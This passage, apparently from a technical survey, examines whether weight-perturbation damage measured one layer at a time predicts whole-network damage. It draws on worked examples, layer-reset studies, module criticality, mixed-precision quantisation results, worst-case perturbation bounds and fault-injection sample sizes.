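The same formula works for margins. In the cat example it gives −0.35 − 0.25 − 0.2 + 1 = 0.2, the amount the linear estimate left out.

The interaction arises because the later layer receives a different input. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) separates the total error at each layer from the error that the layer itself introduces. If S and S′ are the clean and disturbed signals, and W′ is the altered version of W, then for layers without a nonlinearity

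S_l − S′_l = W_l (S_{l−1} − S′_{l−1}) + (W_l − W′_l) S′_{l−1}

The first term is the error from earlier layers, and the second is the error the current layer adds. This is why changing the cat network's second weight adds an error of 0.60 if the first weight has already changed, but 0.80 if it hasn't.

### When the interactions cancel

Suppose every weight gets independent noise with mean zero. A cross-layer term multiplies the changes in one layer by unrelated changes in another, so it averages to zero. If the cat network's weights each move up or down at random, by 0.5 and 0.4, the product is +0.2 for two of the four combinations and −0.2 for the other two. The gradient term averages to zero as well, which leaves

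average rise in loss ≈ ½ Σ_l σ_l² tr(H_ll)

where σ_l is the noise in layer l and tr(H_ll) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H_ll. Each term in this sum is the average rise from perturbing that layer alone, so the single-layer results add up to the whole-network result.

Single-layer results add up to the whole-network result only if both tests use the same noise per weight. A tester who perturbs each layer by a vector of length 1, and then the whole network by a vector of length 1, has no reason to expect the results to add up. The noise also has to be small enough for the Taylor expansion to hold, and the tester has to average over many draws because the cross-layer terms cancel only on average.

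Many changes to different layers are not independent. Pruning sets every weight it removes to zero, and resetting several layers reverses changes that occurred together during training. A worst-case search chooses changes whose interactions raise the loss.

### A chain of 20 weights

A simple network shows how quickly the sum can fail. It multiplies an input of 1 by 20 weights in a row, each with a trained value of 1. The correct output is 1, so the trained network has a squared-error loss of zero.

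If one weight becomes 1 + σZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian draw, the average loss is σ². If all 20 weights get independent noise of the same kind, the average loss is (1 + σ²)^20 − 1.

| Noise per weight | One layer | Sum of 20 layers | All 20 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 5.00 | 86 |

At 10% noise, the sum of the single-layer damage is only about a tenth less than the whole-network damage. At 50% noise, the true average whole-network damage is 17 times the sum, because terms beyond the second order dominate.

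These are averages over all possible draws, and individual draws vary widely. At 10% noise, about half of them have a loss below 0.09. At 50%, the output usually shrinks towards zero and the loss is close to 1, but a few enormous outputs raise the average to 86. A tester using only a few seeds would probably miss those outputs and conclude that the sum of 5 was too high.

The sum of the single-layer losses can fail to predict whole-network damage when the changes to different layers are coordinated, even if each change is small. In each row of the next table, every weight changes by 10%, so the single-layer losses add up to 0.20.

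| Change to the 20 weights | Sum of 20 layers | All 20 together |
|---|---|---|
| All rise by 10% | 0.20 | 33 |
| All fall by 10% | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Ten rise and ten fall by 10% | 0.20 | 0.009 |

When all the weights rise, the output is 1.1^20, or about 6.7, and the squared error is about 33. Adding the interactions between pairs of layers raises the estimate only from 0.20 to 4.0, since each of the 190 pairs contributes 0.02. The other 29 comes from higher-order terms, including interactions among three or more layers.

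When half the weights rise and half fall, the changes nearly cancel, and the sum of the single-layer damage is about 20 times too high. So a large sum doesn't guarantee severe damage when all layers are perturbed together either.

The chain exaggerates what a uniform rise would do to many real networks, because normalisation layers would remove much of the change in scale.

### Adding up losses of accuracy

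Accuracy can't fall much below chance on average, so adding up the losses from single layers can overpredict the damage to the whole network. In the invented four-layer classifier, adding noise at a level of 0.4 to one layer at a time lowers accuracy by 80, 79, 20 and 11 percentage points. These losses add up to 190 points, but the network can lose only 80 before it is guessing.

For small changes, adding up single-layer results can instead underestimate the damage. In the cat example, changing either weight alone leaves the prediction the same, so the sum shows no loss of accuracy, but changing both weights together changes the prediction.

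The loss largely avoids both problems, so it is usually a better quantity to add up, but it doesn't remove the interactions.

### Resetting layers one at a time and together

Zhang and colleagues tested much larger changes by re-initialising or re-randomising whole layers. They called a layer "ambient" if resetting it barely affected performance and "critical" if resetting it did more harm. They set no fixed threshold because the difference was usually obvious.

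The simplest network tested had three hidden layers of 256 units and recognised handwritten digits. Replacing any one layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting the first layer to its values from before training also did great harm, but resetting any one of the other layers had little effect. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not clearly predict whether resetting it would do harm.

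The later layers became more robust as the network got wider. This effect was weaker on CIFAR10, a harder task with small colour photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a large network trained on an easy task relies on only a few of its layers.

The early layers were again the most sensitive in VGG networks. In ResNets, which are built from blocks with skip connections, the critical layers were spread through the network. Zhang and colleagues compare each of a ResNet's several stages to a small separate network. Blocks that tolerated re-initialisation also tolerated re-randomisation, possibly because the skip connection carries most of the signal.

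The table gives error rates for the larger ResNets, including on the harder ImageNet task. The third column is the average error after re-initialising one block at a time. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks with a group of blocks either frozen at their starting values or removed.

| Task and network | Full network | One block reset | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
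|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet-50 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-101 | 8.53% | 8.87% | 9.21% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-152 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 32.78% | 33.84% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

On CIFAR10, resetting one block of ResNet-152 raises the error by only 0.20 percentage points on average. This average covers 46 of the network's 50 blocks, leaving out the first block of each stage, where the skip connection has to change the shape of the signal. If the increases added up, resetting all 46 blocks would raise the error by 9.2 points, to about 17.7%. So even without interactions between blocks, a change that looks harmless in one block could double the error when made in all 46.

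Zhang and colleagues reset these blocks together. ResNet-18 still performed fairly well on CIFAR10, but the deeper ResNets did not. Many small increases in error could account for part of this, so a digit classifier with five hidden layers provides better evidence of interaction between layers. The network was robust to resetting any one layer after the first, but clearly not to resetting all of those layers together.

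Resetting some smaller groups of layers did less harm. In the digit classifier, resetting two out of every three layers was slightly less harmful, and about half the network could be reset together by choosing alternate layers. Resetting every other block also reduced the harm in the ResNets. The spacing may not fully explain this, since these groups also contained fewer layers. Zhang and colleagues compared several groupings, so the successful one doesn't show that any half of the layers could be reset together.

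A reset breaks the conditions under which single-layer results add up, so it isn't surprising that single resets fail to predict joint ones. The change is large, and re-initialisation removes what the layers learned together. Re-randomisation draws each layer's new values independently, but the average change isn't zero. If the new values have a mean of zero, it is −θ_l, which removes the trained weights entirely.

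A poor result from resetting layers together also doesn't show that all of them needed training. Freezing the blocks from the start did much less harm than resetting them after training, because the other layers could adapt. On CIFAR10, ResNet-152 reached an error of 9.17% with the blocks frozen, 0.63 percentage points above the fully trained network.

Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, found something similar in translation models. They removed attention and feed-forward parts by setting their outputs to zero. Removing three or four unimportant parts at once did not lower translation quality, but removing more lowered it significantly. They suggest that two parts may be redundant with each other, so the model can lose either one but not both. A model trained from scratch without seven of the least important parts scored 27.60 on English-to-German translation,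 compared with 27.56 for the full model.

### Module criticality

Resetting a layer moves it all the way back to its starting values. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) instead measure how far each module can move back towards those values, and how much noise it can tolerate there. They treat each convolution or weight matrix as a separate module, whereas Zhang and colleagues reset whole ResNet blocks.

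Let θ_i⁰ be the module's starting weights and θ_iᶠ its trained weights. The points on the line between them are

θ_i(α) = (1 − α) θ_i⁰ + α θ_iᶠ

so α = 1 is the trained module and α = 0 is a full reset. The tester moves one module along this line, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_i, and leaves the others at their trained values. The module's criticality is the smallest value of

α_i² ‖θ_iᶠ − θ_i⁰‖² / σ_i²

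for which the average training error stays at or below a limit ε. Both α_i and σ_i must lie between 0 and 1, and Chatterji and colleagues use a limit of 0.1 in their comparisons. A module has low criticality if it can return most of the way to its starting values and tolerate a lot of noise there.

Suppose two modules each moved a distance of 10 during training. The first stays within the limit at α = 0.1 with noise of 0.05, giving a criticality of (0.1 × 10 / 0.05)² = 400. The second can return only to α = 0.8, with noise of 0.02, giving (0.8 × 10 / 0.02)² = 160,000. The network's criticality is the sum over its modules, 160,400, and almost all of it comes from the second.

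Chatterji and colleagues wanted to use this sum to explain why some networks do better on new data. They compared nine networks on CIFAR10 and on CIFAR100, a similar task with 100 classes. Lower criticality tended to go with a smaller gap between training and test error. The rank correlation was 0.55 on both tasks, higher than for any other measure they tried.

The correlation is weaker than it looks, because two of the nine networks had no convolutions and did far worse than the rest. Almost any reasonable measure would separate them from the other seven. Without them, the correlation is 0.33 on both tasks.

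The theory behind the measure is a generalisation bound, meaning a mathematical limit on the error on new data. It also contains a sum over modules:

test error ≤ ε + √[(¼μ′ + log(m/δ) + smaller terms) / (m − 1)]

Here m is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, not a weight change. The quantity μ′ adds up the same ratios as network criticality, but for μ′ every module moves back and receives noise at the same time, and the whole disturbed network must stay within the error limit.

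The bound needs this simultaneous search because it applies to one network in which all the modules have changed. The ratios can be added because the noise is independent between modules, but the total damage may not equal the sum of the damage from each module. If any one module can be fully reset on its own while the error stays within the limit, each module has α_i = 0 and a criticality of zero. The sum is then also zero, even if resetting all the modules together would reduce the network to guessing. In that case, the simultaneous search would reject setting every α_i to zero.

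For their comparisons, Chatterji and colleagues search one module at a time, which is easier, so their values aren't the ones the bound requires. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, network criticality is about 220,000. With 50,000 training images, the bound is then at least √(55,000 / 50,000), or about 1.05, before adding the other terms. An error limit above 100% guarantees nothing, so network criticality is more useful for ranking networks than for predicting their error.

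### Additivity in mixed-precision quantisation

Testers who only want to know how noise in every layer affects a network can measure it directly, since perturbing the whole network once takes no more evaluations than perturbing one layer once. Predictions from single-layer results become useful when there are too many combinations to test.

Mixed-precision quantisation is such a case. It stores sensitive layers in more bits and tolerant ones in fewer, to get the best performance within a memory limit. Lee, Liu and colleagues (*FAMPWQ*, 2026) count 224 weight matrices in the blocks of Llama-3-8B, so three possible precisions for each give more than 10^106 combinations. Most fast methods therefore measure the damage from each layer separately and choose the combination with the lowest total. *MXSens* (2026), for example, quantises one layer at a time and measures how much the model's final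 output changes.

There is a theoretical argument for adding up the results. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) relates the rise in perplexity to the error in each layer's weights. As *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) restates the result, for small changes the rise is approximately

Σ_l a_l ‖ΔW_l‖² / ‖W_l‖²

where ΔW_l is the rounding error in layer l and a_l is a constant for that layer. This requires a trained network at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and it holds only to leading order.

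Ordinary rounding also differs from fresh random noise because it produces the same errors each time the test is repeated, so a tester can't average the interactions away. *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) treats the rounding error as random, which is accurate if the method rounds up or down at random and can be a useful approximation at high precision.

Direct tests of whether damage adds up across layers disagree, partly because they use changes of very different sizes. Lee and colleagues rounded two pairs of layers in LLaMA-7B to 3 bits. Rounding layers 10 and 11 separately increased perplexity by 0.0084 and 0.0079, a total of 0.0163, while rounding them together increased it by 0.016315. For layers 5 and 25, the separate increases totaled 0.0174 and the joint increase was 0.017412.

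They conclude that interactions are negligible for choosing precisions. However, each pair raised perplexity by only about 0.3%, and the expansion predicts that separate effects should add when they are this small. Two pairs are also weak evidence about a model with every layer rounded. The agreement may be less exact than it appears, since rounding the separate results to four decimal places could shift their sum by 0.6%.

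Bablani, Mckinstry and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Methods for Mixed Precision Neural Network Quantization*, tested more pairs and larger changes. Starting with a 4-bit version of the image classifier ResNet-50, they reduced 80 random pairs of layers to 2 bits without retraining. The sum of the accuracy losses from reducing each layer alone had a correlation of 0.98 with the joint loss from reducing both. This is good evidence that the sum ranks pairs in nearly the right order, but not that it predicts the size of the joint loss, because the correlation would be perfect even if every joint loss were twice the sum.

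In a second experiment, they trained 135 versions of ResNet-50, each with 2 to 46 of its layers at 2 bits. They fitted a formula that predicts accuracy by adding up a fixed effect for each layer. On versions held out of the fitting, its predictions had a correlation of 0.9994 with the true accuracy and a typical error of 0.068 percentage points.

This shows that effects can add up almost perfectly across many layers, but it doesn't show that single-layer tests can predict them. Bablani and colleagues estimated the effects from networks with many layers changed. They also trained every network for 30 epochs after choosing its precisions, which can let the layers adapt to each other's errors. The experiment took about 1,080 hours of GPU time, so it isn't a practical substitute for a sweep.

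Single-layer results can still lead to good choices of precision, because their sums only need to be lower for the better combinations. When Bablani and colleagues reduced the precision of one layer at a time and retrained the network briefly, the resulting choices were nearly as good as those from the fitted formula. Assigning precisions with Lee and colleagues' layer-by-layer measure raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity by 0.42, compared with 1.19 with random assignment.

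### Including pairs of layers

Sometimes the sum picks the wrong combination. Deng and colleagues give an example from ResNet-34, another image classifier, with two layers rounded to 2 bits:

| Layers rounded | Separate increases in loss | Sum | Joint increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 19 | 0.115 and 0.140 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
| 22 and 23 | 0.246 and 0.148 | 0.394 | 0.254 |

The second pair, layers 22 and 23, does less damage than the first, even though the sum of the single-layer results makes the first pair look much safer. Layers 22 and 23 are consecutive convolutions in the same block, and their errors partly compensate for each other. A tester who looked only at the single-layer sweep would have protected layer 22 as the most fragile of the four.

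To avoid such mistakes, Deng and colleagues measure the interaction between every pair of layers and include it when choosing the precisions. They tested the method with and without the interactions on five image classifiers, using three size limits for each. The table gives the accuracy without the interactions, then with them.

| Network | Smallest size | Middle size | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
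| ResNet-34 | 54.47%, 62.59% | 70.37%, 70.38% | 71.67%, 72.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 53.22%, 60.13% | 72.51%, 73.10% | 75.35%, 75.42% |
| MobileNetV3 | 43.80%, 49.85% | 67.52%, 68.00% | 71.75%, 71.81% |
| RegNet | 32.84%, 41.40% | 73.48%, 73.98% | 77.51%, 77.53% |
| ViT-base | 54.42%, 66.60% | 70.75%, 76.15% | 74.05%, 77.88% |

At the smallest sizes, including interactions adds 6 to 12 percentage points. At the larger sizes, it adds less than one point for the four convolutional networks. This fits the expansion, since milder rounding makes smaller changes. ViT-base, the only transformer, still gains 3.8 points at its largest size. One transformer isn't enough to show that interactions matter more in transformers generally, and the small interactions in LLaMA-7B are evidence against it.

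Measuring every pair of layers takes far more evaluations than measuring each layer alone. The method in *Augmenting Hessians with Inter-Layer Dependencies for Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2023), which also adds pairwise interactions, needs l(l − 1)/2 + l evaluations for l layers. For the 224 matrices of Llama-3-8B, that is 25,200 evaluations instead of 224, even with only one reduced precision. Deng and colleagues needed about an hour on one GPU for ResNet-34.

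Measuring interactions only between nearby layers would save time. *Mix-QSAM* (2025), a method for an image-segmentation model, includes a term for each pair of neighbouring layers. But when Deng and colleagues counted only interactions within the same block, the results were significantly worse, so interactions between more distant layers can matter too.

Each interaction is a small difference between much larger losses, so chance variation in a small test set can obscure it. Deng and colleagues had to correct their table of interactions mathematically before using it. Their program found a solution in seconds with the correction, but failed to find one in more than three hours without it.

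Fine-tuning makes the choice of precisions less important. At a size of 8.87 MB, Deng and colleagues' version of ResNet-34 reached 44.40% accuracy, while two methods that only add up layer sensitivities reached 9.96% and 0.51%. After fine-tuning with the rounding in place, the three scored 72.34%, 72.00% and 72.08%.

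## Worst-case perturbations in one layer and across layers

A worst-case test searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. It is the right test if an attacker can choose the change or an engineer needs a guarantee that no small change will alter a prediction.

### Every one-layer change is also a whole-network change

Evans and Tanner prove that, under the same norm budget, the worst whole-network change is at least as damaging as the worst change to any single layer. A whole-network test can include the worst one-layer change because the unchanged weights in the other layers add nothing to the norm. The smallest change that causes a given error therefore shrinks or stays the same as more layers are allowed to change.

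The cat example shows this. Its weights are 2 and 1.5, and the margin reaches zero when their product falls to 2.

| Weights allowed to change | Smallest change that brings the margin to zero |
|---|---|
| First only | 0.67 |
| Second only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.44 |

The same argument works if the limit applies to each weight separately, as in Tsai and colleagues, provided that the limit is the same however many layers can change. If the tester lowers the limit when more layers can change, the whole-network test may exclude the one-layer change.

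This argument doesn't determine how much worse the whole-network result will be. In the linear estimate, the layers' squared gradient norms add up, so the whole-network damage is at most √L times the damage from the worst layer, or about 4.5 times for 20 layers. It reaches that maximum only when all the layers have equal gradient norms. In the chain of 20 weights, halving the output takes a change of 0.5 if only one weight changes. Lowering all 20 weights by 3.4% also halves it, and that change has a total length of only 0.15.

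Under random noise, unlike worst-case perturbations, the whole network can look less fragile than one of its layers. In the two-layer linear example, random noise of length 1 made layer A look six times as fragile as the whole network, because in practice random whole-network noise spreads its length over all 10,100 weights instead of concentrating it in layer A. At equal noise per weight, the whole network is at least as fragile as each layer in the linear estimate, but this may not hold for large noise.

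### The smallest change to one layer

Suppose a tester wants a network to give one input a particular set of scores and can alter only layer l. Evans and Tanner find the smallest change that does this by working backwards:

1. Choose the new scores. To make the network give a wrong answer, they lower the correct class's score and raise the runner-up's, each by half the margin plus 0.001.
2. Work back through the later layers to find what layer l would have to output, before its nonlinearity, to produce those scores. Call the difference from its current output v.
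3. Find the smallest weight change δ_l that produces v from the layer's input, so that δ_l z_{l−1} = v.

For a single input, the solution and its length are

δ_l = v z_{l−1}ᵀ / ‖z_{l−1}‖²,  ‖δ_l‖ = ‖v‖ / ‖z_{l−1}‖

Each row of weights affects the output only through its product with z_{l−1}. Any part of a row's change perpendicular to z_{l−1} would make the change larger without affecting the output, so the smallest solution has no such part.

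The required change therefore depends on the layers before and after the perturbed one. A layer is fragile if its input is large, which depends on the earlier layers, or if a small change in its output is enough to change the scores, which depends on the later ones.

Take an invented network with three layers and two units in each. Its input is (1, 1), and its weight matrices have these rows:

| Layer | First row | Second row | Output |
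|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Second | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |
| Third | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (6, 5) |

The ReLUs after the first two layers have no effect here because all the outputs are positive. The scores are 6 for "car", the correct class, and 5 for "bus", so the margin is 1. The smallest changes that would bring both scores to 5.5 are:

| Layer changed | Required change in its output | Length of its input | Smallest weight change |
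|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.319 | 1.414 | 0.225 |
| Second | 0.451 | 2.236 | 0.202 |
| Third | 0.707 | 3.162 | 0.224 |

The first layer's output needs to move less than half as far as the third layer's, but the first layer's input is also less than half as long, so the two effects almost cancel.

The formula gives the smallest change that produces the chosen scores, but a smaller change may alter the prediction, since other pairs of equal scores also bring the margin to zero. In the second layer, a change of 0.200 is enough if the tester doesn't require both classes to score 5.5. In the last layer, moving the two scores by equal amounts always requires the smallest change.

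For several inputs, z_{l−1} becomes a matrix with one column per input, and the formula uses its pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that works for any matrix. Similar inputs can make the required weight change much larger. Suppose the tester wants to change the output for one image but not for another, and their activations are 8 degrees apart. The weight change can then act only on the small part of the first image's activations that the second doesn't share, so it must be about seven times as large as for the first image alone. With too many inputs, there may be no exact solution, and the formula gives the closest fit.

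The later layers also have to be reversible near their current values. Evans and Tanner use LeakyReLU in their main test of the formula because it multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, so no information is lost. Ordinary ReLUs work as long as their inputs stay positive. Pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values into one, can't be reversed exactly. With pooling, the method still gives a change that works, but there may be a smaller one.

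Evans and Tanner tested the formula on one input to a five-layer network that sorts points on a plane into four classes. The smallest changes for the first through fifth layers were 0.421, 0.198, 0.151, 0.104 and 0.105. The change for the first layer was about four times as large as for either of the last two, so the first layer was the most robust by this measure.

### A lower limit for any scope

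For changes across several layers, Evans and Tanner give a lower limit instead of an exact formula. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which is the furthest the scores can move for each unit of weight change. To alter the prediction, the correct class's score and a rival's have to move towards each other by at least the margin m. The cheapest way is to move each by m/2, which changes the list of scores by a length of m/√2. Any change δ that alters the prediction must therefore satisfy

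‖δ‖ ≥ m / (√2 L)

If only layer l changes and the later layers act linearly, L is ‖z_{l−1}‖ times the most that the later layers together can stretch a vector. In the car example, the lower limits for the three layers are 0.138, 0.123 and 0.224. The limit for the last layer equals the smallest change. The other two are below the smallest changes for their layers because the direction that the later layers stretch most isn't the best one for closing the gap between car and bus.

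For a large network or a wider scope, Evans and Tanner estimate L iteratively. They move the weights in scope slightly in a random direction, record how the scores change, use backpropagation to find a direction that moves the scores further, and repeat. About ten rounds were enough in their experiments. For all three layers of the car network together, the slopes at the trained weights give a limit of about 0.085.

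A strict guarantee requires a value of L that holds for every change within the budget. An estimate from slopes at the trained weights is not enough, because the slopes change when several layers change, and L could be larger a short distance away.

### Required changes in ten layers and in Phi-2

Evans and Tanner trained a ten-layer network on 1,000 points from the same four-class task to see how the required weight change depends on which layers can change. Its hidden layers had 32 units and no nonlinearity. They changed the label of one training point and retrained the network, with a penalty for moving the weights from their original values. In some runs they let only one layer change, and in others layers 1 to k, freezing the rest.

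The total change in layers 1 to k decreased as k increased, as the inclusion argument predicts. With more layers available, each can contribute a little.

When only one layer could change, the first layer needed the largest change. The required change dropped sharply at the second layer, rose gradually through the middle of the network, and fell again at the last layer. It therefore rose with depth through most of this network, whereas it mostly fell in the five-layer network. Later layers were not consistently more fragile in the worst case, even for the same task.

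The lower limit followed a similar pattern to the single-layer results, and the search found no change smaller than the limit. This is encouraging because such limits can become extremely loose in deep networks. However, the retraining also had to keep the other 999 points in their classes, which the limit doesn't account for, and this may explain part of the gap.

The exact formula doesn't strictly apply to Phi-2, a language model with 32 blocks, because its later layers aren't reversible. Evans and Tanner therefore replaced them with a linear approximation based on their slopes. The estimated changes were smaller in later layers, such as layer 30, than in earlier ones, so later layers seem more sensitive.

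They then used the estimates to predict how far Phi-2 could be compressed by lowering the rank of its matrices from the full 2,560, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the weights. The linear approximation gave an estimated minimum rank of about 1,900 for keeping the outputs on the validation examples unchanged, while the more cautious lower limit gave about 2,100. Evans and Tanner treat the approximation as a measure of sensitivity, not as a formal certificate, because it is reliable only for small changes.

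### How far an error can grow

Tsai and colleagues start from the limit instead. If no weight in layer l can move by more than ε_l, how far can the margin fall? For any layer except the last, their answer is

fall in margin ≤ ε_l × ‖z_{l−1}‖₁ × R_{l+1} × … × R_{L−1} × ‖w_t − w_j‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values. Each term bounds one stage of the error's path through the network:

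- ε_l ‖z_{l−1}‖₁ is the largest error that the altered weights can cause in any one output of layer l.
- R_k is the largest row sum in layer k, counting every weight as positive. It is the most that layer k can multiply the largest error it receives. The nonlinearities can't make the error any larger.
- w_t and w_j are the last layer's rows of weights for the correct class and a rival. The sum of their absolute differences limits how much of the error reaches the margin.

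For the last layer, the bound is 2ε_L ‖z_{L−1}‖₁, because the correct score can fall while the rival's rises.

In the car example, suppose every weight in the first layer can change by up to 0.035. Both inputs are 1, so each output of the first layer can change by up to 0.07. The absolute values of the weights in each row of the second layer sum to 2, so each of that layer's outputs can change by up to 0.14. The last layer's rows differ by 1 and −2, whose absolute values sum to 3, so the margin can fall by at most 0.42.

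When several layers change, the bound is a sum with one term for each changed layer. Tsai and colleagues replace the clean activations with the largest activations that the allowed changes in earlier layers could produce, so the bound for all layers is greater than the sum of the single-layer bounds.

The car network is small enough to compare the bounds with the true worst case:

| Layers changed, each weight by up to 0.035 | Bound on the fall in margin | Largest actual fall |
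|---|---|---|
| First | 0.420 | 0.280 |
| Second | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| Third | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| All three | 1.055 | 0.885 |

The clean margin is 1, so the bound can't rule out a wrong answer when all three layers change, although no change of this size causes one. The bound guarantees that the prediction stays correct for changes of up to about 0.033 per weight, and the true limit is about 0.040.

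The bounds also make the first layer look the most fragile, when the second actually is. The bound for the first layer assumes that errors in that layer can lower the second layer's first output and raise its second output by the full 0.14 at the same time. But the first output falls furthest when both errors are negative, and the second rises furthest when one is positive and the other negative, so no single change can do both.

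Tsai and colleagues describe a case in which they expect the bound to be exact. The middle layer's rows all have the same absolute sum, and the last layer's weights are all positive, with every weight for one class larger than the matching weight for the other. For the bound to be exact, the signs of the middle layer's weights also have to let the errors add up. For example, if the last layer's rows were (2, 3) and (1, 1), the car network would meet all of their conditions, but the largest fall from changing the first layer would be 0.28, against a bound of 0.42.

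The gap can become enormous in deep networks. Suppose each later layer has 512 units and random weights with a standard deviation of 0.0625, a common choice at the start of training. A row's absolute sum is then about 25. Eight such layers multiply the bound by more than 100 billion, yet a typical small error would keep roughly the same length after passing through them and their ReLUs. Evans and Tanner call these bounds pessimistic, because each layer's term is a separate worst case. Training changes the numbers, but multiplying worst cases together remains a problem.

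### Why worst-case and random rankings can differ

In AlexNet, random noise did the most damage in the first layers. In the five-layer network, the first layer needed the largest worst-case change, and in Phi-2 the later layers seemed more sensitive. These results don't contradict each other because they come from different networks. But random and worst-case tests can also rank the layers of the same network in opposite orders.

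The five-layer results are for one input, and another input might have a different fragile layer, whereas a random test usually covers a whole test set. A worst-case change for the whole test set has to damage the predictions for many inputs at once, which is harder if they are sensitive to different weights. For example, if 10,000 images have margin gradients of equal length, all at right angles to one another, a change aimed at all of them lowers each margin by only a hundredth as much as a change of the same length aimed at one image. In a layer where the gradients point in similar directions, the shared change loses much less of its effect. A layer can therefore be robust for each image separately and still be the weakest for the test set as a whole.

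Which layer looks more robust also depends on how the size of a change is measured. Evans and Tanner measure the absolute length of the change, whereas Cheney and colleagues scale the noise in AlexNet to each layer's weights. If the five-layer network's first layer had weights with a total length of 10 and its last layer had weights with a total length of 2, the required changes of 0.421 and 0.105 would be 4.2% and 5.3% of those lengths. The last layer would then look slightly more robust than the first.

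Rescaling works with LeakyReLU just as it does with ReLU, and it could also change the first layer from the most robust to the most fragile. Dividing the first layer's weights and biases by 5 and multiplying the second layer's weights by 5 would lower the smallest change to the first layer from 0.421 to 0.084 and raise the smallest change to the second from 0.198 to 0.99.

The worst-case comparison between layers depends on whether the limit applies to the perturbation's total length or to each weight's change. In the two-layer linear example, layers A and B have gradient norms of 3 and 4, so B is 1.3 times as fragile as A under a limit on total length. Under a limit on each weight's change, B is 13 times as fragile if all the weights within a layer have equally steep slopes, because B has 100 times as many weights that can each move by the full amount.

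The tests also differ in whether the tester chooses the direction of the perturbation or draws it at random. In the linear estimate for a single input, this difference alone doesn't change how the layers rank at equal noise per weight, because random and worst-case damage both grow with the gradient norm. It can change the ranking when the tester measures the average loss near the end of training, where the gradient is close to zero and the damage depends on curvature. The average rise in loss from random noise depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions, while the worst-case rise depends only on the largest curvature.

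Suppose one layer has a curvature of 100 in one direction and is flat in all the others, while another layer has a curvature of 1 in each of 1,000 directions. The table gives the rise in loss.

| Layer | Random noise of 0.01 per weight | Worst-case change of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One steep direction | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 gentle directions | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The second layer is ten times as fragile as the first to random noise, but the first is 100 times as fragile as the second to worst-case perturbations. The second layer is therefore the greater concern for an engineer who expects random hardware errors, and the first for one who expects an attack.

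To find out why two rankings disagree, a tester can run both tests on the same network with the same inputs and the same measure of perturbation size, then change one of these at a time.

### What a gradient search can show

For most networks, the practical worst-case test is a gradient search, like the one that Tsai and colleagues use. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, to an accuracy of 58.73%. A 200-step search that changed no weight by more than 0.001 reduced accuracy to 13.08%. With a limit of 0.0015, accuracy fell to 10.15%, almost the same as guessing.

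These figures are lower bounds on the worst-case damage, since a better search might have found a more damaging change. The search follows the gradient from its starting point, so it can stop at a change that does more damage than any nearby, even if a worse one exists elsewhere. If it finds no damaging change, the network may be robust, or the search may have failed.

Evans and Tanner show how far the change found by a search can be from the smallest change that produces the wrong class. For each layer of the five-layer network, they trained a change to produce the wrong class, with a penalty on its size. The table compares the results with the exact formula.

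| Layer | Formula | Search with a penalty of 1 | Search with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | Prediction unchanged |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | Prediction unchanged |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | Prediction unchanged |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406 | 0.112 |

With the weak penalty, the search succeeded in every layer, but its changes were 1.3 to 3.9 times as large as necessary. They also gave a different ranking, making the second layer appear more robust than the first. The search went far past the point where the prediction changed, and the margin for the second layer was −15.17.

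The stronger penalty brought the results for layers 4 and 5 to within 7% of the formula, but the search failed in the other three. At a penalty of 200, it failed in all five. A tester who had run only the search at 200 might have concluded that every layer was safe, but the search failed because the penalty was too strong for it to make a large enough change.

The tester can easily remove some of this error by taking a change the search found to alter the prediction, shrinking it in small steps until the original prediction returns, and reporting the smallest size that still worked. Repeating the search from several starting points and with different penalties also helps. The result is still only an upper limit on the size of the smallest damaging change. A valid Lipschitz limit gives a lower limit, and the true value lies between the two.

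By the inclusion argument, if a whole-network search does less damage than a one-layer search under the same budget, it has missed a more damaging change that was allowed. The tester can restart the whole-network search from the worst one-layer change and keep the most damaging change found, so that the whole-network result can't be weaker than the one-layer result.

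## How many trials each scope needs

A random test only estimates how fragile a layer or network is, because a different set of random draws would give a slightly different result. In a single-fault campaign, even a "network-wise" one, each trial corrupts one bit of one weight and either causes a failure or doesn't, so a standard formula gives the number of trials needed.

### The sample-size formula

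Ruospo and colleagues simulate permanent faults that hold one bit at 0 or at 1. At 32 bits per weight, ResNet-20 has 268,346 × 32 × 2 = 17,174,144 possible faults. To estimate what share of them cause failures, the tester draws n at random:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults, p is the failure rate, and e is the margin of error. The confidence level sets t, which is 2.58 for 99%. The tester doesn't know p in advance, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n.

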